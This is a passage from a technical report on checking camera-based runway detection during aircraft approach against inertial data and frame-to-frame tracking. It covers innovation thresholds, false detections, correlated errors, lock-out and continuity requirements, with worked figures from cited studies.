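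Klushyn and colleagues saw this in their results, where the covariances were less accurate for the aircraft's position than for the corners in the image. They attribute the difference to the linear approximation that converts corner covariances into position covariances, and to small errors in the camera's calibration and mounting, which the conversion treats as exactly known. Mounting errors also affect a test done in the image, but there the designer can add them directly to *S* as a few pixels of uncertainty.

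A tightly coupled test also works when only part of the runway is visible. In the real approach images that Fritsch and colleagues used for training, an average of 3.4 of the 4 corners and 4.7 of the 5 runway lines were visible. When too few corners are visible to compute a pose, the filter can still compare each visible line with its predicted position.

Loose coupling works with a vision system that supplies only a pose, such as Daedalean's, and an innovation in metres is easier to relate to the width of a runway. It also leaves a complete camera-only pose, unaffected by the inertial data. The main drawback is that the corners' two spare numbers are lost when the corners are reduced to a pose, so the vision software has to run its own consistency test before it passes the pose on.

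### Matching the image to the right moment

The aircraft keeps moving while the network processes an image. If a vision output arrives 0.2 seconds after the exposure, the example aircraft has flown 14 m further. If it was also yawing at 5 degrees a second, it has turned by 1 degree, which shifts the runway by 35 pixels in the image. A test against the aircraft's current state would therefore reject an accurate output.

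The software therefore has to compare the output with the inertial state at the moment of exposure. A simple way is to store recent states with their times, look up the one for the exposure time when the output arrives, and calculate the innovation from it. The filter must then carry the correction forward to the present. If the position was wrong by 2 m and the velocity by 0.5 m/s at the exposure, the position 0.2 seconds later needs a correction of 2.1 m.

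*Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* (Watanabe, Manecy and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter designed to handle delayed images, developed in the joint European and Japanese project VISION. The system itself triggers the camera, and the filter receives the trigger signal without delay, so it has the exposure time before the vision software produces a result. While waiting for that result, the filter prepares the calculation that will carry the correction forward in time. It is an error-state Kalman filter, which estimates the errors in the INS solution instead of the aircraft's motion itself. This suits delayed images because those errors change slowly even when the aircraft is moving fast.

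Systems without such a trigger rely on timestamps, which can be wrong. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* treats the measurement time itself as uncertain, and points out that the usual assumption that measurements are processed the instant they are taken fails on real hardware. When the aircraft is rotating at 5 degrees a second, a timing error of 10 milliseconds shifts the prediction by 1.7 pixels, more than three times the mean corner error that Valentin and colleagues reported. The timing error matters mainly in rough air, because the aircraft hardly rotates on a steady approach.

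### Landing systems that combine the two

Several groups have built landing systems that use both a camera and inertial data. Most of these systems use the inertial data to help find the runway or to improve accuracy, and their rejection rules are simpler than the innovation test.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Robust and Real-time Visual-Inertial Pose Estimation for Fixed-wing Aircraft Landing*, used real flight data from a Y12, a small twin-engined transport with a forward-looking infrared camera, at Pucheng airport in China. Their software uses the inertial pose to project the surveyed runway corners into the image, enlarges the resulting outline to allow for drift, and searches only inside it. A conventional line detector then finds line segments, and the software discards those whose angle or distance from the predicted runway edge is too large. It fits the runway's edges to the remaining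 segments.

The position errors stayed within 1 m at heights between 40 and 90 m. Below 40 m they fluctuated, which Yu and colleagues attribute to errors in detecting the runway. With 16 reference points, the distance error was 0.03 per cent at 200 feet, 0.39 per cent at 100 feet and 2.65 per cent at 60 feet. Yu and colleagues did not measure how well the line filter would stop a false runway.

The design also shows how easily camera and inertial data become mixed. Software that searches only near the predicted runway cannot detect one far from it, so its outputs, including wrong ones, will pass a later innovation test more often. Yu and colleagues also calculate the image positions of the reference points from the inertial pose, shifted by the offset between predicted and detected corners. The final pose is therefore partly inertial, and comparing it with the INS again would count some of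 the same evidence twice.

*A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner* (Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The system starts its image search from one satellite position and then follows the runway by vision, to keep the search independent of the filter's estimates. At intervals, however, it compares the search area with the one the filter predicts, and resets to the predicted area if the two differ by too many pixels. This is a plausibility check of a kind, but a risky one, because if false camera outputs have already made the filter's estimate wrong, the reset would move the search to the wrong place.

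Their filter tests the runway's centreline in the image. The detected line and the camera together define a plane, and the measurement is a unit vector perpendicular to it. The filter calculates the same vector from two surveyed runway points and the predicted pose, and the difference between the two vectors is the innovation. The vector has three components, but its fixed length leaves only two independent, as Kraïem and colleagues note. A chi-squared test on the innovation should therefore use two degrees of freedom. When the aircraft is directly above the extended centreline, the plane stays the same whatever the aircraft's height or distance, so the line can reveal a sideways error but not a wrong height.

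In simulated landings of a Boeing 747 at Toulouse, with images from Microsoft Flight Simulator, the system first detected the runway about 12 km out. The lateral error averaged zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m, and the vertical error averaged 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. In darker images, errors reached nearly 2 m at long range, and the aircraft could touch down up to 3 m from the centreline. These figures are probably optimistic for a real aircraft, because the simulation supplied the aircraft's exact position instead of a satellite receiver's estimate, and the autopilot switched to the true deviations if the vision software lost the runway.

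*Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* reports simulations of the VISION filter; flights on an unmanned aircraft with two different vision systems were still to come. The filter is loosely coupled because it takes a complete six-number pose as input. According to Thys and colleagues, a later paper from the project added integrity monitoring adapted from satellite navigation. *Positioning of aircraft relative to unknown runway* (Gróf, Bauer and Watanabe, 2022) extends the work on delayed images to runways the system has no data for, and adds airspeed measurements as an input.

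C2Land, a project led by the Technical University of Braunschweig, combined optical and inertial data with ordinary satellite navigation to land aircraft at airports without ground equipment. Thys and colleagues rank its flight experiments among the most advanced in the field. The university also has long experience with the opposite check, in which a camera monitors the aircraft's other instruments. Hecker's *Optical Aircraft Positioning for Monitoring of the Integrated Navigation System* traces that idea back to the 1960s. Both checks use the same mathematics. A large innovation shows that the camera and the INS disagree, but the software needs a third source, such as a second IMU, to establish which is wrong.

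The tightly coupled design by Thys and colleagues keeps satellite data out of the camera's filter. A false satellite signal therefore cannot distort the prediction that the software uses to test the camera, as long as the INS started from an accurate position.

Comparing these systems is difficult because each group used its own data. Large public collections such as LARD contain single images, but an innovation test needs a continuous sequence with matching inertial measurements. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator built to fill this gap. One prescribed flight path drives both the simulated IMU and a pair of virtual cameras, so the images and inertial data agree exactly until the user adds an error. The simulator also records the true position of every runway feature. It does not include a monitor, but developers can use it to inject a known fault, which would be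 unsafe on a real approach, and measure how long their own test takes to respond.

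## How does following the runway from frame to frame expose false outputs?

A runway is fixed to the ground, so its image has to move and grow in a predictable way as the aircraft approaches. Software that follows the runway from frame to frame can reject a detection that appears in the wrong place, lasts only a frame or two, or grows at the wrong rate. It can check position and duration from the camera images alone, but it also needs the aircraft's speed to check growth.

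### Linking detections into a track

Daedalean's detector network treats each frame separately, so it may report the runway in one frame, miss it in the next, and report both the runway and a road in the third. The tracker that Balduzzi and colleagues describe sorts these detections into tracks, ideally one for each runway in view, and runs a separate Kalman filter for each track. The filter is two-dimensional. It predicts where the runway's bounding box will be in the image, not where the aircraft is in space.

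The software repeats these steps for every frame:

1. It estimates how the camera has moved since the last frame, using distinctive details of the scene that appear in both images.
2. Each filter predicts where its runway's box should now be.
3. If a new detection is closer to a prediction than a set distance, the association threshold, the software adds it to that track and the filter uses it as a measurement.
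4. A detection that fits no existing track starts a new one.
5. The software deletes any track that has gone too many frames without a detection.
6. It updates the confidence of the remaining tracks. A track becomes available for selection only when it has enough detections and its confidence is high enough.

Suppose the association threshold is 40 pixels and a filter predicts the centre of its box at (2100, 1480). A detection at (2112, 1475) is 13 pixels away and joins the track. Another at (2300, 1500) is 201 pixels away, so it starts a new track. This keeps the second detection out of the first track but doesn't prove that it is false. If no matching detection appears over the next few frames, the new track expires before a pilot or an autopilot can select it.

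The estimate of camera motion matters most when the aircraft turns. In a turn of 5 degrees a second, the scene would shift by 246 pixels over the 1.4 seconds between detector runs on the Florida prototype. Two parallel runways 200 m apart are only 72 pixels apart in the image at 3 nautical miles, so with an association threshold wide enough to allow for that shift, the software could attach a detection of one runway to the track of the other. Subtracting the rotation first allows a much tighter threshold. Gyroscopes could supply the same correction without relying on the images under test.

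*Efficient Multi-Timescale Event Representations for Feed-Forward Object Detection* (2026), a study outside aviation, added Kalman filters that ignored camera motion to an object detector and tested it on recordings from a moving camera. When the filters smoothed both the position and the size of each box, the boxes lagged behind the objects. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the boxes match the real objects, went from 0.636 to 0.635. Smoothing only the size raised it to 0.639. The differences are tiny, but they fit the geometry, because turning a camera moves an object across the image while hardly changing its size.

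### Random false detections and missed frames

Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how the tracker changes the detector's error rates. For simplicity, they assumed that frames are independent, meaning that a mistake in one frame doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely.

False detections scattered at random across the image can form a false track only if several in a row happen to land close together. The probability of this is at most

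(*A p*)ⁿ.

Here *p* is the probability that the network makes a false detection in a given frame, *A* is the fraction of the image covered by the small region where all the box centres must fall, and *n* is the number of detections needed for a track. If *p* is 0.1, *n* is 5, and *A* is 0.01, which in Daedalean's camera is a square about 350 pixels on each side, the probability of a false track is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. Without the tracker, a false detection would get through in one frame out of ten.

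This bound applies to a region chosen in advance. In practice, the first false detection can fall anywhere, and only the other four have to land near it. The probability is then *p*(*A p*)ⁿ⁻¹, or 10⁻¹³, which is a hundred times higher but still negligible. Over the 476 frames of the example approach, it adds up to about one chance in 20 billion.

The tracker also has to keep following a real runway when the network misses it in some frames. With 10 per cent of detections missed, Balduzzi and colleagues put the chance of losing the track within 5 minutes at about 1.6 per cent with a limit of 5 missed frames, and about 1.6 in 10 million with a limit of 10. These figures match a track that ends on the fifth or tenth consecutive miss. Five misses in a row have a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, but 5 minutes contain 1,800 frames in which such a run could begin. Raising the limit by one frame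 makes a loss about ten times less likely. Over the 79 seconds of the example approach, the chance of a loss with a limit of 5 is about 0.4 per cent.

A higher limit lets the tracker coast for longer. Ten missed frames last 1.7 seconds. If the aircraft banked at 30 degrees throughout, it would move about 8 m off its predicted path, which is 5 pixels at 3 km. Its heading would also change by nearly 8 degrees, which would shift the runway by about 270 pixels in the image. The tracker can therefore coast for that long only if it has a good estimate of the camera's rotation.

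Requiring several detections also delays the start of a track. If the network misses a runway with probability *q* in each frame, the average number of frames before *n* consecutive detections is

((1 − *q*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *q*.

In Balduzzi and colleagues' example, with *q* at 0.05 and *n* at 5, the delay is 5.84 frames. At 6 frames a second, that is just under a second, during which the aircraft flies 68 m. The detector on the Florida flights ran only every 1.4 seconds, so a delay of the same number of frames would last about 8 seconds.

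The independence assumption makes all of these results too optimistic, because glare can hide a runway for many frames in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues write that a complete assessment would include such correlations. If the network still missed 10 per cent of frames overall, but each miss had an even chance of being followed by another, the chance of ten misses in a row during 5 minutes would rise from 1.6 in 10 million to about 16 per cent.

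### Why real objects get through

The false detections on the Florida flights were real objects that the network mistook for runways, such as the river with two bridges. On one approach of the second flight, the system established a track outside the runway and gave wrong guidance, and a similar failure occurred two approaches later. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false detections mostly to a lack of training data and to a deliberate choice of settings. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the designer sets the minimum score to accept. Daedalean had favoured a low minimum to miss fewer runways, although this meant accepting more lookalikes.

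Tracking does not remove false detections of fixed objects that resemble a runway, such as rivers. A river looks almost the same a sixth of a second later, so the network will probably mistake it for a runway again, and the error probabilities for each frame cannot be multiplied as if they were independent. Because the river is fixed to the ground, its box also moves as the filter predicts, and each new detection falls within the association threshold.

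If the network mistook the river for a runway in 90 per cent of frames, five consecutive detections would take an average of 6.9 frames, or just over a second. At 50 per cent, they would take an average of 62 frames, or about 10 seconds. Five detections at that rate would take only 10 frames on average if they did not have to be consecutive, and the tracker's description specifies only a minimum number. The tracker also maintains the false track by coasting through frames in which the network correctly ignores the river.

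Other parts of Daedalean's design have to catch such objects. The software matches detections against its runway database, so a false track can cause trouble only near a real runway. This check rules out most rivers and roads, but not taxiways, access roads or closed runways at the airport.

The design also includes an out-of-distribution check, which was not running on the Florida flights. It is meant to detect images unlike those the network learned from, using the uncertainty estimates of the network that measures the runway's geometry, including the disagreement between its four copies. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on false detections collected in flight and reported a recall of 96.4 per cent and a precision of 98.6 per cent at their chosen setting. Recall rises as the setting becomes more permissive, so the figures appear to mean that the check kept 96.4 per cent of the real runways,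 and that 98.6 per cent of the images it kept showed one. The runways it wrongly rejected were hard to see, very far away or very close.

According to Balduzzi and colleagues, the later version of the system recognizes the situation that produced wrong guidance in Florida and withholds guidance. That is encouraging, but the developers already knew about this failure, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle kinds of objects they have not yet encountered.

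Balduzzi and colleagues class a false detection as a minor failure in a system that only advises the crew, because a pilot can see that the highlighted object is not the runway. For a fully autonomous aircraft, they class undetected wrong guidance as catastrophic, because the aircraft could fly into the ground, and they call for an independent monitor. The rate at which the runway grows in the image could form part of such a monitor.

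### Checking how fast the runway grows

The width of the runway's near end in the image, in pixels, is

*w* = *f W* / *Z*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *W* is the runway's real width and *Z* is the distance to the runway threshold. As the aircraft closes at speed *v*, the width grows at a rate of *f W v* / *Z*² pixels a second. Dividing this by *w* gives the fractional growth rate:

growth rate / *w* = *v* / *Z*.

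In the example approach, the runway is 30 pixels wide at 3 km and grows by 2.3 per cent, or 0.7 pixels, a second. At 500 m it is 180 pixels wide and grows by 14 per cent, or 25 pixels, a second. Dividing 1 by the fractional growth per second gives the time left before the aircraft reaches the runway threshold, which is 43 seconds at 3 km and 7 seconds at 500 m. The focal length and the runway's real width cancel in this calculation, so neither is needed to measure the time from the camera images.

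Distance does depend on the assumed width. If the software assumes a width *W*′ when the real one is *W*, it multiplies every distance by *W*′/*W*. The closing speed that it derives from successive distances is wrong by the same factor:

*v*′ = *v* × *W*′ / *W*.

If the runway width in the database is 10 per cent too small, the speed calculated from the images is 63 m/s instead of 70 m/s. A headwind could cause the same reduction, so motion limits would not catch the error. An INS measures speed over the ground, so comparing the two speeds rules out wind as the cause. If a 23 m wide taxiway were mistaken for the 45 m runway, the calculated speed would be 137 m/s.

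The software can detect the difference only if it measures the width accurately enough. The table shows the error in closing speed when the software compares two widths measured 5 seconds apart, again assuming an independent error of half a pixel in each width, a figure from Valentin and colleagues.

| Distance at the start | Width in the image | Growth per second | Time to runway threshold | Error in closing speed |
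|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 30 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 43 s | 13 m/s |
| 2,000 m | 45 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 29 s | 5.4 m/s |
| 1,000 m | 90 pixels | 6.3 pixels | 14 s | 1.2 m/s |
| 500 m | 180 pixels | 25 pixels | 7 s | 0.3 m/s |

The 7 m/s discrepancy from the database error is too small to distinguish from measurement noise at 3 km. It reaches three times the measurement error when the aircraft is a little over 1 km out, 15 seconds from the runway threshold and roughly 240 feet above it. Fitting a line through all 30 frames in the 5 seconds would increase that distance to about 1.7 km, if the errors in those frames were independent.

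With only two measurements, the taxiway would reach the same level at about 1.7 km, which is not much earlier even though its speed discrepancy is nearly ten times larger. This is because the taxiway covers fewer pixels and the wrong assumed width magnifies the noise as well as the speed.

A mark on the lens is easier to detect because it does not grow. Starting at 3 km, a real runway would widen by 4 pixels in 5 seconds, and the typical error in measuring that change is only 0.7 pixels. The mark would also stay in the same place in the image when the camera turned. But a parallel runway of the correct width would pass the check because it grows at the correct rate.

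The check should measure the near end of the runway instead of the tracker's bounding box. The box's sides are parallel to the image edges, so rolling the camera changes its width. For a runway 3 km long, seen from 3 km out on the centreline, 10 degrees of roll widens the box by about 2 pixels, as much as 3 seconds of flight would. Daedalean's geometry network measures the near end directly, but from an image shrunk to 128 pixels across, with the runway filling at most a third of the width. At 1 km, half a pixel in that image corresponds to about one pixel in the original.

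Once the near corners have left the picture, the software can run a similar test on the runway's edges, which the detector by Fritsch and colleagues can still find. The spread of the two long edges in the image depends on *W* / *h*, where *h* is the camera's height above the runway, so the spread grows at a fractional rate equal to the sink rate divided by the height. At 500 m, the example aircraft is about 42 m up and the spread grows by about 9 per cent a second. A width 10 per cent too small would imply a sink rate of 3.3 m/s instead of 3.7. The software would need an accurate measurement of vertical speed to confirm such a small difference.

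### Runway trackers since 2025

Several landing systems from 2025 and 2026 improve the network's output for each frame and leave continuity over time to later software. Klushyn and colleagues' network locates the corners of several runways in a single pass, without cropping the image for a second network. They describe passing the resulting position to an extended Kalman filter, which combines it with data from other sensors.

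A tracker could scale its association threshold with the network's corner uncertainties, using the same Mahalanobis distance as the innovation test. The threshold would then be tight for a sharp runway and looser for a blurred one. But if the network's uncertainty estimates were too low, as they could be in fog, the threshold would be too tight and the tracker could drop a real runway.

Any of these systems will routinely have to tell neighbouring runways apart. The training images that Fritsch and colleagues used show 1.49 runways on average and up to four. Bougacha and colleagues write that airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic, whereas the first version of LARD covered only airports with one. Their new version includes 260 airports, some with one runway and some with more.

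The new images still cannot test a tracker, because the generator drew the camera positions at random, ten for each of three distance ranges on every runway. But the generator also accepts a list of poses from the user. Bougacha and colleagues suggest converting trajectories from ADS-B, the position reports that aircraft broadcast, so a developer could render a recorded approach frame by frame. Those reports do not include pitch or roll, so the developer would have to add realistic rotation.

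## How tight can a threshold be before good frames are rejected?

A check that tests every frame has hundreds of chances to reject a good one on each approach. Even in calm air with the camera working normally, random vision errors sometimes add up to a large innovation, and the test cannot distinguish such a frame from a false output. With a higher threshold, the check rejects fewer good frames but accepts false outputs with larger errors.

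### From one frame to a whole approach

Suppose the camera reports a pose, which is six numbers, and the software tests it with the squared Mahalanobis distance *d*². If the errors are Gaussian, independent from frame to frame and as large as the filter expects, a good frame exceeds a threshold *x* with probability

*p* = e^(−*x*/2) × (1 + *x*/2 + *x*²/8).

At a threshold of 22.5, *p* is 0.001, so one good frame in a thousand fails. The example approach has 476 frames, and the probability that at least one of them fails is

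1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁷⁶ = 1 − 0.999⁴⁷⁶ = 0.38.

About 38 per cent of approaches would therefore have a nuisance rejection. To reduce that to one approach in a thousand, *p* has to fall to about 2 in a million, which requires a threshold of 36.6. Because *d*² is a squared distance, this widens the limit from 4.7 standard deviations to 6.0. The tails of a Gaussian distribution fall off so steeply that a limit 28 per cent wider makes rejections almost 500 times rarer.

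However, the wider limit lets more bad frames through. Suppose the sideways innovation has a standard deviation of 13 m and is uncorrelated with the other five quantities. A single frame then has an even chance of failing when its sideways error is 54 m at a threshold of 22.5, or 73 m at a threshold of 36.6. The chance of catching a 65 m error in one frame drops from 78 per cent at the lower threshold to 28 per cent at the higher one.

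A higher threshold lets larger faults pass, so the protection level has to grow. The protection level is an upper bound on the pose error that holds with a specified probability even if the check has missed a fault. The system declares the camera unavailable when this bound exceeds the alert limit, which is the largest error that is safe for the operation. Beyond some point, raising the threshold to keep the camera in use therefore makes it unavailable more often. This trade-off follows from *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), which uses the single-frame corner test, but it also applies to tests over time.

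### When the predicted errors are wrong

The calculation depends on the shape and size of the vision errors. The table shows how the same two thresholds perform when the errors are independent but otherwise differ from the filter's assumptions. The heavy-tailed row uses a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which resembles a Gaussian near the middle but produces large errors more often. Its overall spread matches the prediction.

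| Actual errors | Frames failing at 22.5 | Approaches affected | Frames failing at 36.6 | Approaches affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as predicted | 0.1% | 38% | 0.0002% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian, 20% larger than predicted | 1.6% | over 99.9% | 0.03% | 13% |
| Heavy-tailed, spread as predicted | 1.6% | over 99.9% | 0.28% | 74% |
| Gaussian, 30% smaller than predicted | 0.000003% | 0.0015% | almost none | almost none |

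The 20 per cent row is based on a real network. Valentin and colleagues found that its corner predictions were well calibrated, meaning that errors of each size occurred about as often as predicted. They still suggest increasing every predicted standard deviation by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. A mismatch of that size would raise the share of affected approaches from one in a thousand to one in eight.

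Correcting it on validation images may not be enough, because Klushyn and colleagues note that errors in operation are typically larger than those in training. They therefore recalibrate on separate images that represent the intended conditions. In their tests on photographs of people, predicted uncertainties were less accurate for small objects than for large ones. If the same is true for runways, good frames will be rejected most often at the start of the approach, when the runway is only 16 pixels wide.

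Daedalean's network, by contrast, overestimated its uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each error on their validation images by its predicted standard deviation. Accurate predictions would have given these ratios a standard deviation of 1, but it was between 0.51 and 0.73 for the six image parameters. They attribute this mainly to disagreement between the four copies of the network, which exaggerated the uncertainty.

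Such a system would produce very few nuisance rejections, but it would also miss more faults. If the true spread is 0.7 times the predicted spread, a false output has to be wrong by about 6.4 true standard deviations, instead of 4.2, to have an even chance of being rejected at a threshold of 22.5. Valentin and colleagues prefer slight underconfidence for safety. Underconfidence keeps the filter from giving a bad output too much weight, though it makes the chi-squared test less sensitive.

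The Daedalean figures exclude one runway where the errors were clearly biased, probably because the network had too little training data. Most of the bias on the validation images came from runways the network had never seen. A bias of two predicted standard deviations in just one of the six quantities would raise the share of good frames that fail at a threshold of 22.5 from 0.1 to 2.6 per cent. The extra rejections would all occur at the airports with the bias, so an average over many airports would understate the problem for crews who regularly fly there.

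### How often do very large errors occur?

A threshold that good frames almost never exceed depends on the far tail of the error distribution, where developers have the least data. Balduzzi and colleagues found that their network's errors were approximately normal, but departed from normal mostly in the extreme quantiles, which contain the errors that cause rejections.

Klushyn and colleagues explain one reason these tails can be heavy. The standard training objective for their type of network gives almost no weight to very large errors, so training does little to correct them. On the photographs of people, they compared how often a body joint's true position fell inside a predicted region with how often it should have. For the larger version of one network, the average gap was 2.5 percentage points before any correction. Rescaling the Gaussian uncertainties made their overall size more accurate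 but could not correct the shape of the distribution, and the gap widened to 6.0 points. Using a Student-t distribution instead reduced the gap to 0.2 points.

Their runway errors were closer to Gaussian, at least in conditions like those in training. But even a mild departure from Gaussian matters at the rates a landing system needs. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the threshold would have to rise to about 190 to limit nuisance rejections to one approach in a thousand. A sideways error of about 180 m would then have only an even chance of failing the test.

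Ordinary validation sets are too small to show how tight a threshold can be before it rejects too many good frames. Valentin and colleagues report that their single-frame statistic closely matched the chi-squared distribution on 1,261 validation images. Only about one of those images should lie beyond a one-in-a-thousand threshold, so the match is little evidence about a threshold that good frames should exceed hundreds of times less often. To show with 95 per cent confidence that good frames fail no more than 2 times in a million, a developer would need about 1.4 million independent good frames, equivalent to 3,000 approaches like the example, without a single failure.

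Collecting the images is feasible, though expensive. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a million frames would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view and about six weeks of labeling by 20 professional annotators. However, consecutive frames from a flight are far from independent.

### Errors that last for seconds

The same haze, shadow or worn marking affects many frames in a row, so successive vision errors tend to be alike. The integrated autocorrelation time measures how long this lasts. Counted in frames, it is

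*τ* = 1 + 2 × (*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + *ρ*₃ + …),

where *ρ*ₖ is the correlation between errors *k* frames apart. For independent errors, *τ* is 1. Over a long series, *N* correlated frames provide about as much information for an average as *N*/*τ* independent ones.

Balduzzi and colleagues calculated *τ* for five of the six quantities that Daedalean's network measures, averaging the correlations over all the real approaches in the training set. It ranged from 2.7 seconds for the angle that describes the spread of the runway's edges to 3.5 seconds for the vertical position of the vanishing point. At 6 frames a second, that is 16 to 21 frames, so the 476 frames of the example approach contain only about 23 to 29 independent errors.

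Autocorrelation times can differ widely between approaches. They were between 0.6 and 1.6 seconds on one approach to a runway in the training set, and between 0.6 and 6 seconds on an approach to Buochs, in the validation set. Some network errors also last only one frame, so a designer has to allow for isolated errors as well as persistent ones.

When errors are correlated between frames, good frames are rejected in runs. In a model where each error is 89 per cent of the previous one plus new noise, the autocorrelation time is 18 frames. At a threshold of 22.5, one good frame in a thousand still fails, but about 35 per cent of those failures are followed by another in the next frame, compared with 0.1 per cent if the errors were independent.

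Correlated errors weaken rules that wait for several bad frames. Suppose the system raises an alarm only when at least three of any five consecutive frames fail. If errors were independent, about 3 approaches in a million would have a false alarm. If each failure instead had a 35 per cent chance of being followed by another, about 4 per cent of approaches would have one. In that case, 27 per cent of approaches would have at least one failed frame, so the rule would make false alarms about 7 times rarer than alarming on every failure. With independent errors, it would make them more than 100,000 times rarer. Testing frames 3 seconds apart would make the errors more independent, but three of those frames span 6 seconds, during which the aircraft flies 420 m.

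Correlation between errors also makes averaging less effective. If sideways errors have a standard deviation of 13 m, the average of 30 frames has a standard deviation of 2.4 m when the errors are independent, but 8.5 m in the correlated model. If a designer assumed independence and set the limit so that one good average in a thousand caused a false alarm, 36 per cent would actually cause one. Widening the limit to restore the intended rate would cut the chance of detecting a steady 13 m error within 5 seconds from 99 per cent to 4 per cent.

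Daedalean's pose filter has the same difficulty, because it assumes that errors are independent and underestimates its uncertainty when they are not. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it by adding random errors to two simulated approaches, one straight and one curved, with sideways deviations of around 200 m, and repeating each run 20 times. The raw poses were noisy, especially on the curved approach, but the filtered poses had no large outliers. Real errors would probably leave more noise in the filtered output, because the simulated errors were independent from frame to frame.

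Balduzzi and colleagues list several remedies, including finding out why the errors are correlated, allowing for the correlation in the safety analysis, and using a filter designed for correlated errors. Such a filter can estimate the slowly changing part of the vision error as an additional unknown. It then gives less weight to a run of similar frames, which makes its uncertainty estimate more realistic. However, it can also treat a slowly growing false output as ordinary vision error and leave it uncorrected.

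### What happens after a rejection?

A single rejected frame does almost no harm. The filter coasts until a later frame passes the test, and with inertial data the position uncertainty hardly grows in a sixth of a second. A low threshold for skipping a frame therefore makes sense, with a much stricter condition for declaring that the camera has failed.

How quickly the uncertainty grows depends on how accurately the filter estimates the aircraft's motion. If a test of sideways position alone is set to reject one good frame in a thousand, its limit is 3.29 standard deviations. If the filter's position is uncertain by 2 m and the camera's by 13 m, the combined uncertainty is 13.2 m and the limit is 43 m. After 10 seconds of coasting with a velocity uncertainty of 0.1 m/s, the limit is still 43 m, to the nearest metre.

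Without inertial measurements, the filter has to allow for manoeuvres. If it treats the displacement from a 10 degree bank as two standard deviations, the limit is 56 m after 5 seconds and 150 m after 10 seconds. By 10 seconds, it could accept a taxiway 140 m to one side as the runway. The wider limit also makes reacquisition easier, because the real runway is likely to be within the limit when the camera finds it again.

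When the Florida prototype lost track of the runway in a hard turn, its pose filter extrapolated the aircraft's position until the system found the runway again. That kept guidance available, but Balduzzi and colleagues list an extrapolated pose among the possible causes of wrong guidance in their fault tree, a diagram of how a failure can arise. A system that extrapolates therefore needs a limit on time or uncertainty, beyond which it withdraws the guidance.

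### When the filter itself is wrong

A filter that has drifted can reject good frames indefinitely, a failure known as lock-out. Suppose a slowly moving false output has pulled the filter's position estimate 80 m to one side, and the network then detects the real runway again. The filter's calculated accuracy is still 2 m, so its limit is 43 m and about 99.8 per cent of the good frames fail. Each rejection also discards the correction that would have moved the estimate back.

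An accurate INS can make lock-out last longer, because the small uncertainty that helps an inertial check catch false outputs also keeps the limit narrow when the prediction is wrong. If the filter's velocity uncertainty is 0.1 m/s, the limit grows only to 48 m after a minute of coasting, and more than 99 per cent of good frames would still fail. In the camera-only filter, the manoeuvre allowance would widen the limit to 80 m in about 7 seconds, after which half of the good frames would pass.

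Designers can shorten the lock-out in several ways, each with its own cost.

The simplest remedy is to increase the filter's uncertainty faster after repeated rejections. If the combined uncertainty reached 24 m after 5 seconds, the filter could begin to accept the runway 80 m away. But it could also accept a taxiway 80 m from the real runway if the false output persisted for 5 seconds.

A stricter method restarts the filter from the camera only if the rejected outputs agree with one another and with the aircraft's measured motion. This would exclude scattered false detections, but a steady detection of the wrong runway would still pass because that runway is also fixed to the ground. The restart would then replace a correct estimate with a false one.

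The software can also run a second filter on the rejected outputs while leaving the first unchanged. If the two continue to disagree, it can use a third source, such as satellite navigation, to choose between them. If there is no third source, it can withdraw guidance. This keeps the system from accepting a false runway merely because it persists, but some good approaches will end in a go-around.

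Another option is to reduce a suspicious frame's influence gradually instead of rejecting it outright. A filter based on a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom can multiply the influence of a six-number output by

16 / (10 + *d*²),

with *d*² measured against the distribution's scale. An average output has a *d*² near 6 and keeps its full influence. At a *d*² of 22.5, the factor is 0.49, and at 100 it is 0.15. Good frames can therefore pull a drifted filter back. A persistent false output can pull a correct filter away in the same manner, although more slowly than if the filter gave it full weight.

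### How many interruptions are acceptable?

Aviation standards express this as continuity, the probability that guidance available at the start of an operation will last until the end. For satellite navigation on Category I approaches, the least demanding precision approaches, Annex 10 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) allows a continuity risk of at most 8 in a million in any 15 seconds.

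For the example camera, that would be a permitted risk of 8 in a million for every 90 frames. If a single rejected frame counted as an interruption, no more than about 9 good frames in 100 million could fail. With perfect Gaussian errors, the threshold would have to be 43.6, or 6.6 standard deviations. If the errors were 20 per cent larger than predicted, the risk would be almost 400 times the permitted level, so this would be a fragile way to meet the requirement.

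The requirement is much easier to meet if only gaps too long to coast through count as interruptions. At a threshold of 22.5, with a 35 per cent chance that each failure is followed by another, the chance of a run of ten or more failed frames starting in any 15 seconds would be about 5 in a million. A system that could coast through nine frames, or 1.5 seconds, would therefore be within the limit. If the chance of another failure were 80 per cent, the system would have to coast for about 6 seconds. It would then need inertial data, because an unmeasured 10 degree bank could move the aircraft 31 m in that time.

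Missed detections by the network count against the same allowance. Over the 79 seconds of the example approach, ICAO's figure allows an interruption on about 0.004 per cent of approaches. The rate calculated earlier for Daedalean's tracker, with a limit of five missed frames, was 0.4 per cent, a hundred times the allowance. A limit of eight would meet the requirement comfortably, but only if the misses were independent.

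## What does turbulence do to the false-rejection rate?

Turbulence makes nuisance rejections more common because gusts move and turn the aircraft in ways that a prediction may leave out. The size of the increase depends mainly on whether the check has inertial data. A filter that only models a smooth descent treats gust-driven motion as possible vision error, so its designer has to widen the threshold or accept many more rejections. An IMU measures that motion as it happens, so turbulence then adds rejections only where the comparison between camera and IMU is imperfect, for example when their clocks disagree by a few milliseconds.

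### A standard model of gusts

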